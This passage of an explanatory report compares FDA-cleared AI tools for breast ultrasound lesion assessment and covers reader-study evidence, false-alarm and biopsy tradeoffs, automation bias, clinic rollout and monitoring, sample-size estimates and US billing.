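Faster interpretation matters even less where physicians do the scanning themselves. *Comparison of medical image interpretation time between conventional and automated methods* (Alves, Freitas and colleagues, 2024) reports exam times for 27 women with breast lesions. Handheld ultrasound took a physician an average of 10.8 minutes, presumably including the scan, compared with 7.4 minutes for automated ultrasound. BU-CAD's 12-second saving would shorten the handheld exam by about 2%.

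### What 37% would mean in a working day

Suppose a radiologist reads 40 diagnostic breast ultrasounds a day, each taking either two or five minutes, including the report. Suppose also that checking the draft against the referral and the numbers on the images adds 15 seconds per exam that the reader study didn't count.

The software also produces more false alarms. The earlier estimate of 38 extra per 1,000 patients, at a 10% cancer rate, comes to about 1.5 a day here. The table adds an assumed five minutes for each one, for a second look at the images and a longer report. All these inputs are invented except the 37% and the false alarm rate.

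| Minutes per day | Two-minute exams | Five-minute exams |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time without the software | 80 | 200 |
| Saved at 37% | 30 | 74 |
| Spent on extra checks of the draft | 10 | 10 |
| Spent on extra false alarms | 8 | 8 |
| Net saving | 12 | 56 |
| Net saving as a share of reading time | 15% | 28% |

The time saved depends mostly on the baseline reading time, which DeepHealth hasn't published. If the software saves a fixed 12 seconds per exam, as BU-CAD did, the radiologist gains only eight minutes a day whatever the baseline, and the extra checks alone would use that up.

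Biopsies could change the result much more. If every extra false alarm led to a biopsy that took a radiologist 30 minutes, the department would spend another 46 minutes a day on biopsies. Overall, it would then lose 34 minutes a day with two-minute exams and save only 10 with five-minute exams. This is a pessimistic case, because a radiologist who also had a mammogram and an earlier scan would dismiss some of the false alarms. But even half as many biopsies would take more time than the tool saves on two-minute exams.

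## Choosing among AI tools for breast ultrasound

In late 2026, a US clinic can choose from at least four FDA-cleared products: DeepHealth's software, Koios DS, BU-CAD and CadAI-B Dx. Hospital doctors have done the most research on Koios DS. Most of that research points to fewer false alarms but also some missed cancers, the opposite of what DeepHealth's reader study found. The published figures can't be used to rank the products by accuracy, because each company tested its own on different patients with different readers, so a clinic does better to start by deciding what it wants the tool to change.

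### The four products side by side

The FDA cleared version 3.8 of the software from Koios Medical, a New York company, on 2 July 2026. It cleared CadAI-B Dx, made by BeamWorks of Daegu, South Korea, on 12 August, two weeks after DeepHealth's tool and seven months after receiving the application. Innolitics' *CadAI-B Dx* (2026) reprints BeamWorks' summary, which lists BU-CAD's results alongside those of CadAI-B Dx. The table draws on the manufacturers' summaries.

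| | DeepHealth | Koios DS 3.8 | BU-CAD | CadAI-B Dx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the lesion | The software | The user | The software or the user | The software, and the user can adjust it |
| Descriptors | Five | Shape and orientation | Five | Five, plus size |
| Assessment | BI-RADS category | One of four categories aligned with BI-RADS | BI-RADS category | BI-RADS category |
| Malignancy score | No | A marker on a sliding scale | Yes | Yes, 0 to 100 |
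| Report | Drafts a structured report | Exports findings into a draft report | Structured report | Structured report |
| Stated exclusions | None | Normal tissue, surgical sites, images with Doppler, elastography or other overlays | Surgical sites and the same overlays | Surgical sites and the same overlays |
| Reader study | 16 radiologists, 589 cases: LROC AUC +0.073 | 15 physicians, 900 cases: ordinary AUC +0.037 | 16 physicians, 628 cases: LROC AUC +0.037 | 16 physicians, 797 cases: LROC AUC +0.107 |
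| Software alone | Sensitivity 94.7%, specificity 51.4% | Sensitivity 97.6%, specificity 63.2% | Sensitivity 88.3%, specificity 57.9% | Sensitivity 88.1%, specificity 77.1% |

The first row reflects a legal difference. Koios DS falls under eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the rule for software that characterizes lesions somebody has already identified. The other three products fall under the rule for software that both finds and characterizes lesions.

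CadAI-B Dx has two features that DeepHealth's product lacks and a clinic might want. If the physician corrects a descriptor or a lesion marking, CadAI-B Dx recalculates the score and the category, so an edited report is less likely to contain contradictions. Its indications also don't limit it to a single lesion, which makes using it easier to justify for a woman with three masses.

The exclusions distinguish the four products less than they seem to, because none has been shown to be able to read a surgical scar. For breast exams, Koios DS is also limited to women aged 22 or over, so it excludes men with a breast lump who fit DeepHealth's wording.

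FDA clearance lets a company sell a product in the United States, but the company may not have installers and support staff there. DeepHealth's software is already on sale in the country, and AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth lands FDA nod for breast ultrasound AI software* reports that RadNet expects to have it across its centers by the end of the year. A buyer should ask BeamWorks and TaiHao who would install and maintain their software.

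Some clinics may already own a fifth option, S-Detect, which Samsung builds into scanners including the FDA-cleared V7 (Diagnostic Imaging, *Samsung Gets FDA Nod for Versatile V7 Ultrasound System*). The user selects a lesion, and S-Detect proposes descriptors and suggests "benign" or "malignant". The user still has to choose the BI-RADS category (Yoon, 2024, *Case Review in the Workflow of Using Live BreastAssist™ and S-Detect™*, a paper for Samsung). Samsung's Live BreastAssist highlights suspicious areas during the scan, when a sonographer can miss a small cancer (Medical Device Network). None of the four products in the table works during scanning. A clinic should check whether Samsung offers Live BreastAssist on its US machines.

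The FDA database also contains an older product, Breast Companion. Innolitics' *BREAST COMPANION SOFTWARE SYSTEM* reports that readers' specificity rose from 41% to 56% with no real change in sensitivity. A third FDA category covers software that only detects, but Innolitics' *MYN · Analyzer, Medical Image* lists no breast ultrasound product among the category's 20 latest clearances, 16 of which are dental. New products arrive often enough that a buyer should search the database again before signing a contract.

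### How Koios DS works

The user marks the lesion in one or two views, either by drawing a region or by clicking the lesion's center and letting the software draw the region. The software can also detect calipers the sonographer has placed. It then returns one of four categories: benign, probably benign, suspicious or probably malignant. A marker shows where the lesion falls within its category, so a radiologist can see whether a "suspicious" result was close to a neighboring category.

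Koios DS describes only the lesion's shape and orientation, so the radiologist still has to supply the margin, echo pattern and posterior features. It also reads the sonographer's typed text, and its FDA summary, unlike See-Mode's, gives a separate accuracy figure for each part of the lesion's location: 98.3% for which breast, 92.6% for the clock hour and 94.4% for the distance from the nipple. A clinic considering DeepHealth's product should ask for the same breakdown, since a good average can hide a weak result on the clock position.

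In the reader study, 15 physicians read 900 cases with and without the software, a month apart. They were ten diagnostic radiologists, two breast surgeons, two gynecologists and an interventional radiologist. Only four specialized in breast imaging, and three had no experience in it. Their AUC rose by 0.037 (0.030 to 0.044) with the software, more than twice the 0.016 that DeepHealth's readers gained on the same kind of measure. But DeepHealth's readers were all radiologists with a high unaided score, so they had less room to improve.

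Koios' readers also agreed with each other more when they used the software. A measure of how similarly two readers rank the lesions rose from 0.54 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the physicians read some cases twice under the same conditions, they changed their answer 13.6% of the time without the software and 10.8% with it.

That study used a 2019 version of Koios DS. For later versions, Koios tested the software on its own and argued that a better engine would help physicians at least as much. This is reasonable, though physicians might respond differently to an engine with a different balance of missed cancers and false alarms.

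Koios publishes results by age, which are useful for younger patients. Among women under 40, the software's specificity was 77% and its sensitivity was 94% (88% to nearly 100%). Among women 60 and over, specificity was 51% and sensitivity was 98%. The unaided physicians' specificity was about 40% in every age group, so the software's advantage in specificity was greatest for women like the 28-year-old with a lump.

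With version 3.8, the FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan for future updates, which DeepHealth's product lacks.

### What hospital studies of Koios DS found

AuntMinnie (2025) reported a prospective study that Michael Fishman of Mass General Brigham presented in December 2025. Fourteen breast imaging specialists at two academic centers recorded the Koios result for 271 lesions that they had put in category 4 and were sending for biopsy. Every woman had a tissue diagnosis regardless of that result, so Fishman's team knew which lesions were cancers.

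Koios DS rated 126 of the 208 benign lesions as benign or probably benign, a specificity of 60.6%. It gave the same ratings to six of the 63 cancers, so its sensitivity was 90.5%. Radiologists who followed the software would have avoided 126 biopsies of benign lesions and missed six cancers, or one cancer for every 21 of those biopsies.

Those six cancers were 4.5% of the 132 lesions that the software would have spared from biopsy. That is above the 2% limit for follow-up, although with so few cancers the true share could be from about 2% to 10%.

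Five of the six cancers had also shown up on a mammogram or MRI scan, so Fishman suggested that sensitivity "could reach 100%" if the radiologist made the final decision. The study didn't test this, and the sixth cancer had no second scan that could have revealed it. Radiologists who overruled the software whenever another scan looked suspicious would also go ahead with some benign biopsies, so they would avoid fewer than 60%.

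No patient avoided a biopsy in the study, although the study is often summarized as cutting unnecessary ones. The researchers applied the software's output to the biopsy decisions afterward, as AuntMinnie explained in a report on a smaller group of 107 biopsies. In that group, using the software would have avoided 68% of benign biopsies and missed one of 25 cancers. Both results were worse in the larger group.

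Isadora Lima and colleagues in São Paulo studied a harder group of 334 lesions, which MRI had revealed but earlier mammograms and ultrasound scans had not. Doctors then looked for them again with ultrasound. Allegretto reports in *AI spots breast lesions on targeted ultrasound* that 183 were masses and 151 were non-mass lesions, and that 77 of the 334 were cancers. The radiologists and the software each flagged every cancer. Specificity was 12.8% for the radiologists, 19.5% for the software and 28% for the two together.

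The combined figure apparently comes from a rule that counted a lesion as harmless if either the radiologists or the software cleared it, not from radiologists rereading the scans. Of the 257 benign lesions, the radiologists cleared 33 and the software cleared 50. Allegretto writes that one or the other cleared 72, or 28%, which matches the combined figure. None of the 72 was a cancer, which is encouraging, but with so few lesions, the true cancer rate could still be as high as 5%.

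Non-mass lesions made up almost half of this group, which is unusual and valuable because See-Mode reports nothing on them. But the published totals combine them with masses, so the software could have done well on masses and badly on non-mass lesions. A clinic that sees many non-mass lesions should look for separate results before relying on this study.

In April 2026, Harvard radiologist Manisha Bahl presented a retrospective study of 600 lesions in 526 women, in which specificity rose from 70% to 86% with Koios DS. But sensitivity fell from 99% to 91%, according to *What New Research Reveals About AI Software for Breast Ultrasound* (Hall, 2026). Bahl warned that relying too heavily on the software could lead to missed cancers.

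Hall also reports that the software downgraded 43% of the lesions that radiologists had rated 3 or higher, and that two of these were cancers. Two missed cancers are too few to account for the fall in sensitivity from 99% to 91%. A sensitivity that rounds to 99% means at least one miss among at least 67 cancers, so a fall to 91% means at least five more misses. The two cancers may belong to a narrower group, such as lesions downgraded to benign. It is also unclear whether radiologists reread the images with the software or whether Bahl compared the software's own ratings with the original reports.

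Bahl's percentages work out to 144 fewer false alarms and eight fewer cancers flagged among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. In the same group, DeepHealth's readers would raise 38 more false alarms and flag eight more cancers.

An older version of Koios DS raised more false alarms than radiologists did. Nilgun Guldogan's team in Istanbul tested version 2.3.0 on 715 masses, 134 of them cancers. The table in AuntMinnie's *AI predicts malignancy on breast ultrasound* has the sensitivity and specificity figures in the wrong places, but they can be recovered from the predictive values. The software and one radiologist each flagged 132 of the cancers, and a second radiologist flagged 131. The software raised 201 false alarms, against 112 and 142 for the two radiologists. Masses it rated benign or probably benign were less likely to be cancer than in Fishman's study, with two cancers among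 382 such masses, or 0.5%.

### Earlier attempts to reduce biopsies

Researchers were already trying to spare women benign biopsies in 2021, when a team at New York University (NYU) developed a system from 288,767 exams of 143,203 women, using more than half of the exams for training. Imaging Technology News (2021) reports that the system reduced biopsies by 27% in a test on 44,755 exams. Ten radiologists also read 663 exams, and their average accuracy rose from 92% to 96% with the system's help.

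The same article says the NYU system made radiologists 37% better at identifying the disease, which doesn't fit a rise from 92% to 96%. The 37% probably refers to a reduction in false positives, the result in the title of the NYU paper. It is unrelated to DeepHealth's 37%. Krzysztof Geras, who led the NYU work, said the system needed trials in current patients before routine use.

A Chinese team then tested a different system at eight secondary and rural hospitals, where radiologists without breast ultrasound expertise scanned patients already scheduled for biopsy or surgery. The team used the software's result to move lesions above or below the threshold for biopsy. According to Imaging Technology News' *Computer‐Aided Diagnosis Improves Breast Ultrasound Expertise in Multicenter Study* (2023), the team downgraded 87 of 110 lesions from category 4A to 3, and four of the 87 were cancers.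 It upgraded six of 100 lesions from 3 to 4A, and one of the six was a cancer.

The rule would have spared a net 78 women a benign biopsy and left a net three more cancers unflagged. Of the downgraded lesions, 4.6% were cancers, almost the same share as in Fishman's study and again more than BI-RADS allows. Hospitals with few people to perform biopsies or examine the tissue might still find the tradeoff worthwhile, as the Chinese team argued.

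### Why one tool catches more cancers and another raises fewer false alarms

The contrast with DeepHealth's results has several causes, and a difference in quality between the products is only one possibility.

The improvement a tool shows depends heavily on how well its readers did without it. CadAI-B Dx's readers had a specificity of 36% without the software and 55% with it, while their sensitivity rose from 91% to 94%. DeepHealth's readers' specificity fell from about 58% to 54%, while their sensitivity rose from about 86% to 94%. Both groups therefore ended with nearly the same specificity and sensitivity. BeamWorks can advertise a 19-point gain in specificity for CadAI-B Dx largely because its readers, apparently ten radiologists and six other physicians, raised so many false alarms without the software.

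The makers' choice of threshold also matters. The table shows the results for a hypothetical radiologist who adopts all the ratings of a program with an AUC of 0.92. Without help, her sensitivity is 92% and her specificity is 62%. Suspicion scores for cancers and benign lesions are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width.

| Program's cutoff for "suspicious" | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change for the radiologist |
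|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 50% | +6 points of sensitivity, −12 of specificity |
| Middle | 93% | 69% | +1 point of sensitivity, +7 of specificity |
| High | 84% | 84% | −8 points of sensitivity, +22 of specificity |

The program is equally good at telling cancers from benign lesions in all three rows. Its maker would announce that it finds more cancers if the cutoff were low, and that it prevents biopsies if the cutoff were high. DeepHealth's software on its own resembles the program at the low cutoff. CadAI-B Dx, with a specificity of 77%, is closer to the program at the high cutoff.

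Some studies can produce only one kind of result because of the cases they include. In Fishman's study, radiologists had flagged every lesion before the software analyzed it, so by definition they had caught all the cancers and cleared none of the benign lesions. The software could only remove lesions from their list, some benign and some cancerous. See-Mode's study included lesions that radiologists would have left unflagged, so its software could add cancers.

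The rule for combining the radiologist's and the software's assessments can matter even more. In Lima's study, a lesion counted as cleared if either the radiologist or the software cleared it, a rule that can never lower specificity. With the same software, radiologists and patients, requiring both to agree would have cleared only 11 of the 257 benign lesions, for a specificity of 4% instead of 28%.

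For these reasons, the bottom row of the first table is not a ranking of the products. Koios DS on its own had a specificity of 63% in the company's test, 61% in Fishman's study and 19.5% in Lima's. That spread is wider than the gap between any two products in the table.

The companies also scored their tests differently. Koios accepted one year of follow-up as proof that a lesion was benign, while See-Mode required two. BeamWorks penalized its software for misplacing a box around a lesion, but Koios had no boxes to score because the user picks the lesion. The products' reader studies all used existing images. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effectiveness of CadAI-B Dx for Decision Support in Breast Ultrasound* describes a retrospective reading of 797 cases, although BeamWorks registered the study as "interventional", which could suggest a trial on patients.

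### Questions that should decide the choice

A clinic should first check how often its radiologists miss cancers and how many of its biopsies turn out benign. If its specialists already catch nearly every cancer but most of their biopsies are benign, Koios DS has the most relevant evidence, and CadAI-B Dx has the largest reported gain in specificity. If the clinic has general radiologists and worries more about cancers they rate too low, DeepHealth's results fit better, although the true gain may be smaller than eight points.

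A clinic that chooses Koios DS to reduce biopsies also needs a rule for cases where the tool and the radiologist disagree. Fishman's results support looking again when the tool's answer is "benign", but not canceling a biopsy if the mammogram or MRI scan is also suspicious.

A clinic that mainly wants less dictation may care less about accuracy than about how much of the report the software fills in. DeepHealth's software proposes all five descriptors and reads the text on the images, and its parent company has long experience with the thyroid version. Koios DS fills in less of the description. BU-CAD is the only one of the four with published reading times. BeamWorks mentions "meaningful gains in reading efficiency" in its summary but gives no times.

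Automatic lesion detection saves the user a click or two and might draw attention to something on a saved image that the radiologist had overlooked. But it can also put a box around normal tissue, and DeepHealth's user can't move a wrong box. Koios DS analyzes only what a person has chosen, so it avoids those false detections but can't help with an overlooked lesion. BU-CAD and CadAI-B Dx fall between these approaches because the software proposes a region and the physician can change it.

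The readers who will use a tool should resemble those who tested it. Breast surgeons took part in the studies of Koios DS, BU-CAD and CadAI-B Dx, so a surgical practice has at least some evidence for these three. DeepHealth's study is the closest match for a department of board-certified radiologists.

A clinic's existing equipment can decide between two closely matched products. Koios DS can run from the image archive or, since 2019, directly on GE's Logiq E10 scanner, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Koios DS Breast 2.0 AI-based Software* (2019). A clinic with recent Samsung scanners may be able to try S-Detect before paying for anything else. A clinic still undecided between two products can ask both vendors to run their software on the same set of the clinic's past exams with known biopsy results. This removes the differences in patients that distort every comparison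 between the published figures.

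## Introducing the software in a clinic and checking that it works

A clinic can find out within days whether the software works with its scanners and labels, but it needs two years or more to learn whether its radiologists miss fewer cancers. A small clinic may never see enough cancers to be sure. Most of the useful checking therefore happens before the software analyzes a live exam.

### Deciding which exams to analyze

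The clearance limits the lesion analysis to diagnostic exams of patients who have a lesion, so the clinic needs a rule that runs it only on those exams. The safest rule uses the reason for the exam on the referral. If the image archive forwards everything labeled "breast ultrasound", it will also send screening exams, and radiologists will see drafts that describe a lesion in women with no symptoms. Staff can catch this early by checking a list of analyzed exams against the referrals each week.

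On RadNet's August earnings call, Kees Wesdorp said that the software "distinguishes between negative exams, benign lesions, and suspicious findings". This description from the product's owner could mislead a clinic, because See-Mode has published no test on negative exams. A clinic that wants to rely on the software to recognize negative exams should test that first.

The clinic should also decide in writing how to handle unclear cases, such as a woman with three masses or one with a surgical scar. Otherwise radiologists will handle them differently, and the results will be hard to compare.

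### Standardizing views and labels

Sonographers need to save two perpendicular views of every lesion and type its location in one agreed format. In many clinics, one sonographer types "RT BREAST 10:00 4 CM FN" and another types "R 10 N4" for the same spot. See-Mode developed its text recognition on images from 22 institutions in five countries, according to the FDA's published summary. Those images probably covered many styles, but a clinic can't tell whether they included its own abbreviations.

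Problems at this step appear in the drafts as an empty location, a missing measurement or a lesion with no description. If the gaps occur with one sonographer whichever room they work in, the cause is probably the labels. If they occur on one scanner whoever uses it, the cause is more likely the font or the screen layout.

### Connecting the archive and the reporting system

The images have to go from the archive to the software, and the findings from the software to the radiologist's report. Staff can test both transfers with a few made-up patients whose correct reports they know. They should check that each draft reaches the right patient's record and that measurements keep their units, so that 14 mm isn't recorded as 14 cm. They should also change a descriptor, sign the report and check whether the category changed too.

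Radiologists can more easily overlook results that arrive late. If the analysis takes four minutes and the radiologist opens the exam after two, the radiologist will read the images before seeing the software's suggestions, even if the clinic intended otherwise. The clinic can use the time stamps in the software's log to count how often this happens.

Some reporting systems may overwrite the software's draft when the radiologist signs the report. Nobody will notice at first, because the signed report looks normal, but the clinic won't be able to count edits later or work out what the software proposed for a cancer that someone missed. Before going live, the clinic should arrange to keep every original draft with the software's version number.

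### Running the software silently on past exams

In a silent run, the software analyzes the clinic's past exams and nobody uses the output for patient care. The clinic can choose the cases, so this is its best chance to test what See-Mode's published results don't cover.

| Past exams to include | What to count |
|---|---|
| Lesions that turned out to be cancer | How many the software rates 2 or 3 |
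| Benign lesions, confirmed by biopsy or two years of follow-up | How many it rates 4A or higher |
| Exams with no lesion | How many get a box anyway |
| Surgical scars, non-mass lesions and any scanner brand missing from See-Mode's tests | Whether errors are more common than on ordinary masses |

Biopsied cases are often the easiest for a clinic to collect, but testing the software only on them would be misleading. Radiologists had already flagged nearly all of these lesions, so the test would leave out cancers they first rated BI-RADS 2 or 3, which are the ones the software could help them catch. The clinic should also search its records for patients who had a reassuring ultrasound and were diagnosed with cancer within the next two years.

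A silent run can reveal a serious fault but can't measure accuracy precisely. If the software flags 95 of 100 past cancers, its true sensitivity at the clinic could be from about 89% to 98%. Lesion-free exams are easier to find in large numbers, and if the software draws no box on any of 300, its true rate of false boxes is probably below 1%.

The software may also flag a past patient whose lesion everyone thought was benign and who has had no follow-up since. Before the run starts, the clinic needs to decide who will review such cases and who will call the patients.

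### Training readers to disagree with the software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 breast radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with the help of what the researchers described as a new AI system. The system didn't exist, and the researchers chose its BI-RADS suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

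The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half right when the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced readers were also much more likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

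These gaps overstate the harm in a clinic. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so each gap combines the damage from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. The error rate of 12 in 40 was also high, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. Still, the fall was large enough that some of the effect would probably occur in practice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, tested false marks on the image, which are closer to a box on normal breast tissue. Nine readers looked at 20 cases with and without AI. Where the AI had marked a harmless structure, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. With only 30 readings per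 group, this is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers, especially given the mammography result.

A wrong AI suggestion can also change a doctor's plan for the patient without changing the BI-RADS category. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging simulation in which residents saw risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their plan to match the estimate. The opposite, a wrong category with the correct plan, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. The effect may be smaller with DeepHealth's software because it gives no percentage risk and recommends no action, but an audit that checks only categories could miss it.

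Most of the errors a radiologist might be tempted to accept from this software will be ratings that are too high. Its standalone results imply that, among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have cancer, it would rate about 437 benign lesions 4A or higher and about five cancers 2 or 3. A radiologist who accepts every draft will therefore mostly cause unnecessary biopsies. Accepting a 2 or 3 for a cancer will happen much less often but is much more harmful.

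Training radiologists with a sales demonstration of ten well-chosen cases builds their trust before they see the software make errors, as Dratsch's team did deliberately with the first ten mammograms in its study. A better practice set would come from the clinic's own silent run and include cases the software rated too suspicious and cases it rated not suspicious enough. The radiologists would read the set without knowing which cases the software got wrong, then review the answers together. They should also practice correcting a descriptor and then checking the category separately.

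In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies also warn of the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, in which readers reject useful output. See-Mode's readers may have shown this aversion when they ignored the software's good suggestions on indistinct margins. Training that consists only of warnings could make the aversion worse.

### Showing the output during the reading or afterward

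*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three uses of cancer detection software in mammography screening: replacing one of two readers, sorting exams by risk, and advising the radiologist before the decision. The third involves the most interaction with the radiologist, and it is how See-Mode intends its breast software to be used.

Showing the output afterward makes the radiologist form an opinion first. The clinic could then record the radiologist's opinion before and after seeing the output, and count how often the software changed a category and whether the change was right. But the radiologist would have to describe the lesion before seeing the draft, so the software would save much less time. The radiologist could also still abandon the first opinion after seeing the output.

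Dratsch's team didn't compare the two orders. In RSNA (2023), Dratsch said the researchers wanted to explore ways of presenting AI output that encourage critical engagement, so they regarded the question as open at the time. Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is as one safeguard. DeepHealth's software shows only a category, which gives users little indication of its confidence.

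On balance, a clinic should show the output during the reading, because changing the order would make See-Mode's study a poorer guide to the clinic's results. To check for automation bias, a second radiologist could reread about 200 random exams a year without seeing the output or the first report. Radiologists always disagree on some cases, so the clinic needs a similar sample from before the software went live for comparison. If disagreements across the line between categories 3 and 4A become more common, and the first reader's category usually matches the software's in those cases, automation bias is a likely cause.

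### Going live

Starting with one center and a few radiologists limits the damage if something goes wrong. The sonographers should keep their old worksheet ready so they can continue seeing patients when the software or its connection fails.

Early signs of trouble appear in the logs. Radiologists who sign drafts within seconds may not be checking them. Those who delete the output on nearly every exam may have found a fault or stopped using the tool, so someone has to ask them why. The clinic should decide in advance what would make it turn the software off, such as a single draft in the wrong patient's record. It should also report serious problems to DeepHealth, because the FDA has rules for reporting adverse events involving medical devices.

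A group with several centers can learn more by introducing the software at a few of them at a time, in random order. The centers still waiting then serve as a comparison. If biopsies rise only at the centers using the software, it is probably the reason, but a rise at all centers at once probably has another cause.

### What to track

| Measure | What should prompt a closer look | When the clinic will know |
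|---|---|---|
| Biopsy rate | More biopsies per 100 exams, with no more cancers | Within days |
| Share of biopsies that find cancer | A fall | When pathology results arrive |
| Use of category 3 | A shift from 3 to 4A, or from 4A to 3 | The same day |
| Edits to drafts | One descriptor that radiologists keep correcting, or a reader who never edits | The same day |
| Deleted boxes | A jump on one scanner or after a software update | The same day |
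| Cancers found later | Any cancer in a lesion that the report rated 2 or 3 | Six months to two years or more |

The share of biopsies that find cancer is a common measure of quality, but it could stay steady even if the software leads to more biopsies. See-Mode's readers flagged about 10% more patients with the software, and the share of flagged patients who had cancer barely changed. A clinic should therefore also count cancers found per 1,000 exams, which shows whether the extra biopsies are finding more cancers.

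The number of lesions rated category 3 will probably fall, since See-Mode's readers upgraded more of these borderline lesions when they used the software. The clinic can judge whether this helps patients by checking the biopsy results. Suppose 50 lesions that would previously have been rated category 3 are biopsied. If none is cancer, the women had unnecessary biopsies, but if three are, the 6% cancer rate meets the 2% standard that radiologists already use.

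Edits are harder to interpret, because few edits could mean either that the drafts are good or that radiologists aren't checking them carefully. The clinic should count edits separately for each descriptor and each radiologist. "Angular" is worth watching because the software scored poorly on it. If radiologists almost never correct that label, someone should recheck the margins in 30 of the exams that have it.

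Any software update or new scanner can change these numbers. The clinic should record the date of each change and repeat a short silent run on the same past exams so that the results are comparable.

### Why missed cancers take so long to appear

A clinic learns about false alarms quickly because the patient has a biopsy. Missed cancers take longer to discover because a patient whose lesion is rated 2 or 3 goes home without one. A cancer rated 3 may show up at the repeat scan six months later, but a patient whose lesion was rated 2 may not return until her next routine mammogram or until the lump grows. If she goes to another hospital, the first clinic might never hear about the cancer unless it checks a cancer registry.

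This is why See-Mode waited two years before it counted an unbiopsied lesion as benign. A clinic that goes live in January 2027 won't have complete results for that month's patients until January 2029, and by then it may be using a different version of the software.

A late diagnosis doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the cancer may have been invisible on the first scan or in another part of the breast. A radiologist has to go back to the saved images and the original draft to see whether the lesion was there, what the software proposed and whether the first reader changed that proposal.

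### How many exams a clinic needs

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its sensitivity has risen from 86% to 94%, the gain implied by See-Mode's study. It compares patients from before the software with patients from after. The number of cancers it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities. The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference that isn't real at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is (80% power). With the numbers filled in:

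n = 7.84 × (0.86 × 0.14 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 0.08² = 7.84 × 0.1768 / 0.0064 ≈ 217

If 10% of patients have cancer, each group needs about 2,170 exams to include 217 cancers. The "before" group can come from old records. A clinic that does ten diagnostic exams a day would need about ten months to collect the "after" group, and then two more years of follow-up.

| Change in sensitivity | Cancers per group | Exams per group if 10% have cancer | Exams per group if 5% have cancer |
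|---|---|---|---|
| 86% to 94% | 217 | 2,170 | 4,340 |
| 94% to 96% | About 1,860 | About 18,600 | About 37,200 |

The second row uses the smaller gain that remains if misplaced boxes account for most of the eight points. At ten exams a day, the clinic would need more than seven years to collect 18,600 exams, so only a large network could detect a gain that small.

These numbers are minimums because the formula treats every exam as independent. Exams read by the same radiologist tend to have the same errors, so a real comparison needs more exams. See-Mode's study needed only 290 cancers because its radiologists read the same cases with and without the software, which a clinic can't do with live patients.

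A clinic can confirm a change in how often radiologists flag a lesion sooner than a change in sensitivity. Detecting a rise from 46% to 50.6% of patients, as in See-Mode's study, takes about 1,850 exams in each group, not many fewer than for sensitivity. But the clinic knows whether a lesion was flagged on the day of the exam and doesn't have to wait two years. A small clinic should watch how often its radiologists flag lesions and pool its data on missed cancers with other clinics.

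### How RadNet is introducing it

Axente wrote in the announcement that RadNet had tried the software in live clinics under research protocols before the clearance. RadNet planned to have it running across its network by the end of 2026, and Wesdorp repeated that target on the August call.

Roughly a year after the FDA cleared the thyroid software, RadNet (2025) said on its third-quarter 2025 earnings call that it had finished installing it at more than 240 centers. The plan for the breast software is faster, allowing five months for a network of about 440 centers. Centers that already use the thyroid software should have the connections in place, which makes the schedule more plausible, but training radiologists and sonographers can't go much faster the second time.

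News since August has been mostly about reporting in general. Byerly (2026) writes in *RadNet Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, a summary of the company's November call, that Reporting Pro now covers more than 30% of RadNet's exams and should reach all its centers by the end of March 2027. RadNet also aims to automate reports for more than half of its imaging volume by the third quarter of 2027. In August the target was the end of the second quarter, so the plan seems to have slipped slightly. Byerly's account of the digital health business gives no figure for breast ultrasound.

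DeepHealth then presented its product range at the RSNA's annual meeting in Chicago. Imaging Technology News previewed the presentation on 29 November in *DeepHealth to Demonstrate One Intelligent Experience at RSNA 2026* (2026). As of early December, RadNet doesn't appear to have said how many centers use the breast software or whether their biopsy rates have changed.

RadNet could produce better evidence than anyone else. It performs more than 700,000 breast ultrasounds a year, so it could collect 18,600 exams in a couple of weeks, even if only some were diagnostic. It has already run a large study of this kind, which compared standard 3D mammography with an AI-supported workflow in more than 579,000 women at 109 sites (Imaging Technology News, 2025).

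The fast rollout may make the breast software's effect harder to measure, because once every center has it, none is left for comparison. RadNet is also replacing its dictation system, PowerScribe, with Reporting Pro over the same months, so a simple before-and-after comparison of reading times would mix the effects of the two products. The numbers of biopsies and cancers found per 1,000 exams are less likely to depend on the dictation system. RadNet could publish both numbers for each center within a few months of starting to use the software, and a prospective buyer should ask for them.

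## Who pays for it

For now, a US clinic should plan to pay for the software from its own budget. A temporary billing code lets the clinic ask insurers for an extra payment, but insurers don't have to agree, and Anthem, one of the largest, considers the service unproven.

### How a clinic bills for an ultrasound

US clinics bill insurers with CPT codes, which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. For the 28-year-old with a lump, the clinic would probably use 76642, the code for a limited ultrasound of one breast. The payment covers the room, scanner and sonographer (the technical part) and the radiologist's reading (the professional part).

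That code is permanent (Category I). Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, uses the relative value units assigned to such a code to set a national price. Private insurers negotiate their own prices, often starting from Medicare's. The clinic gets the same fee whether or not the radiologist uses AI, so the software has to save enough time to cover its cost or bring in a separate payment.

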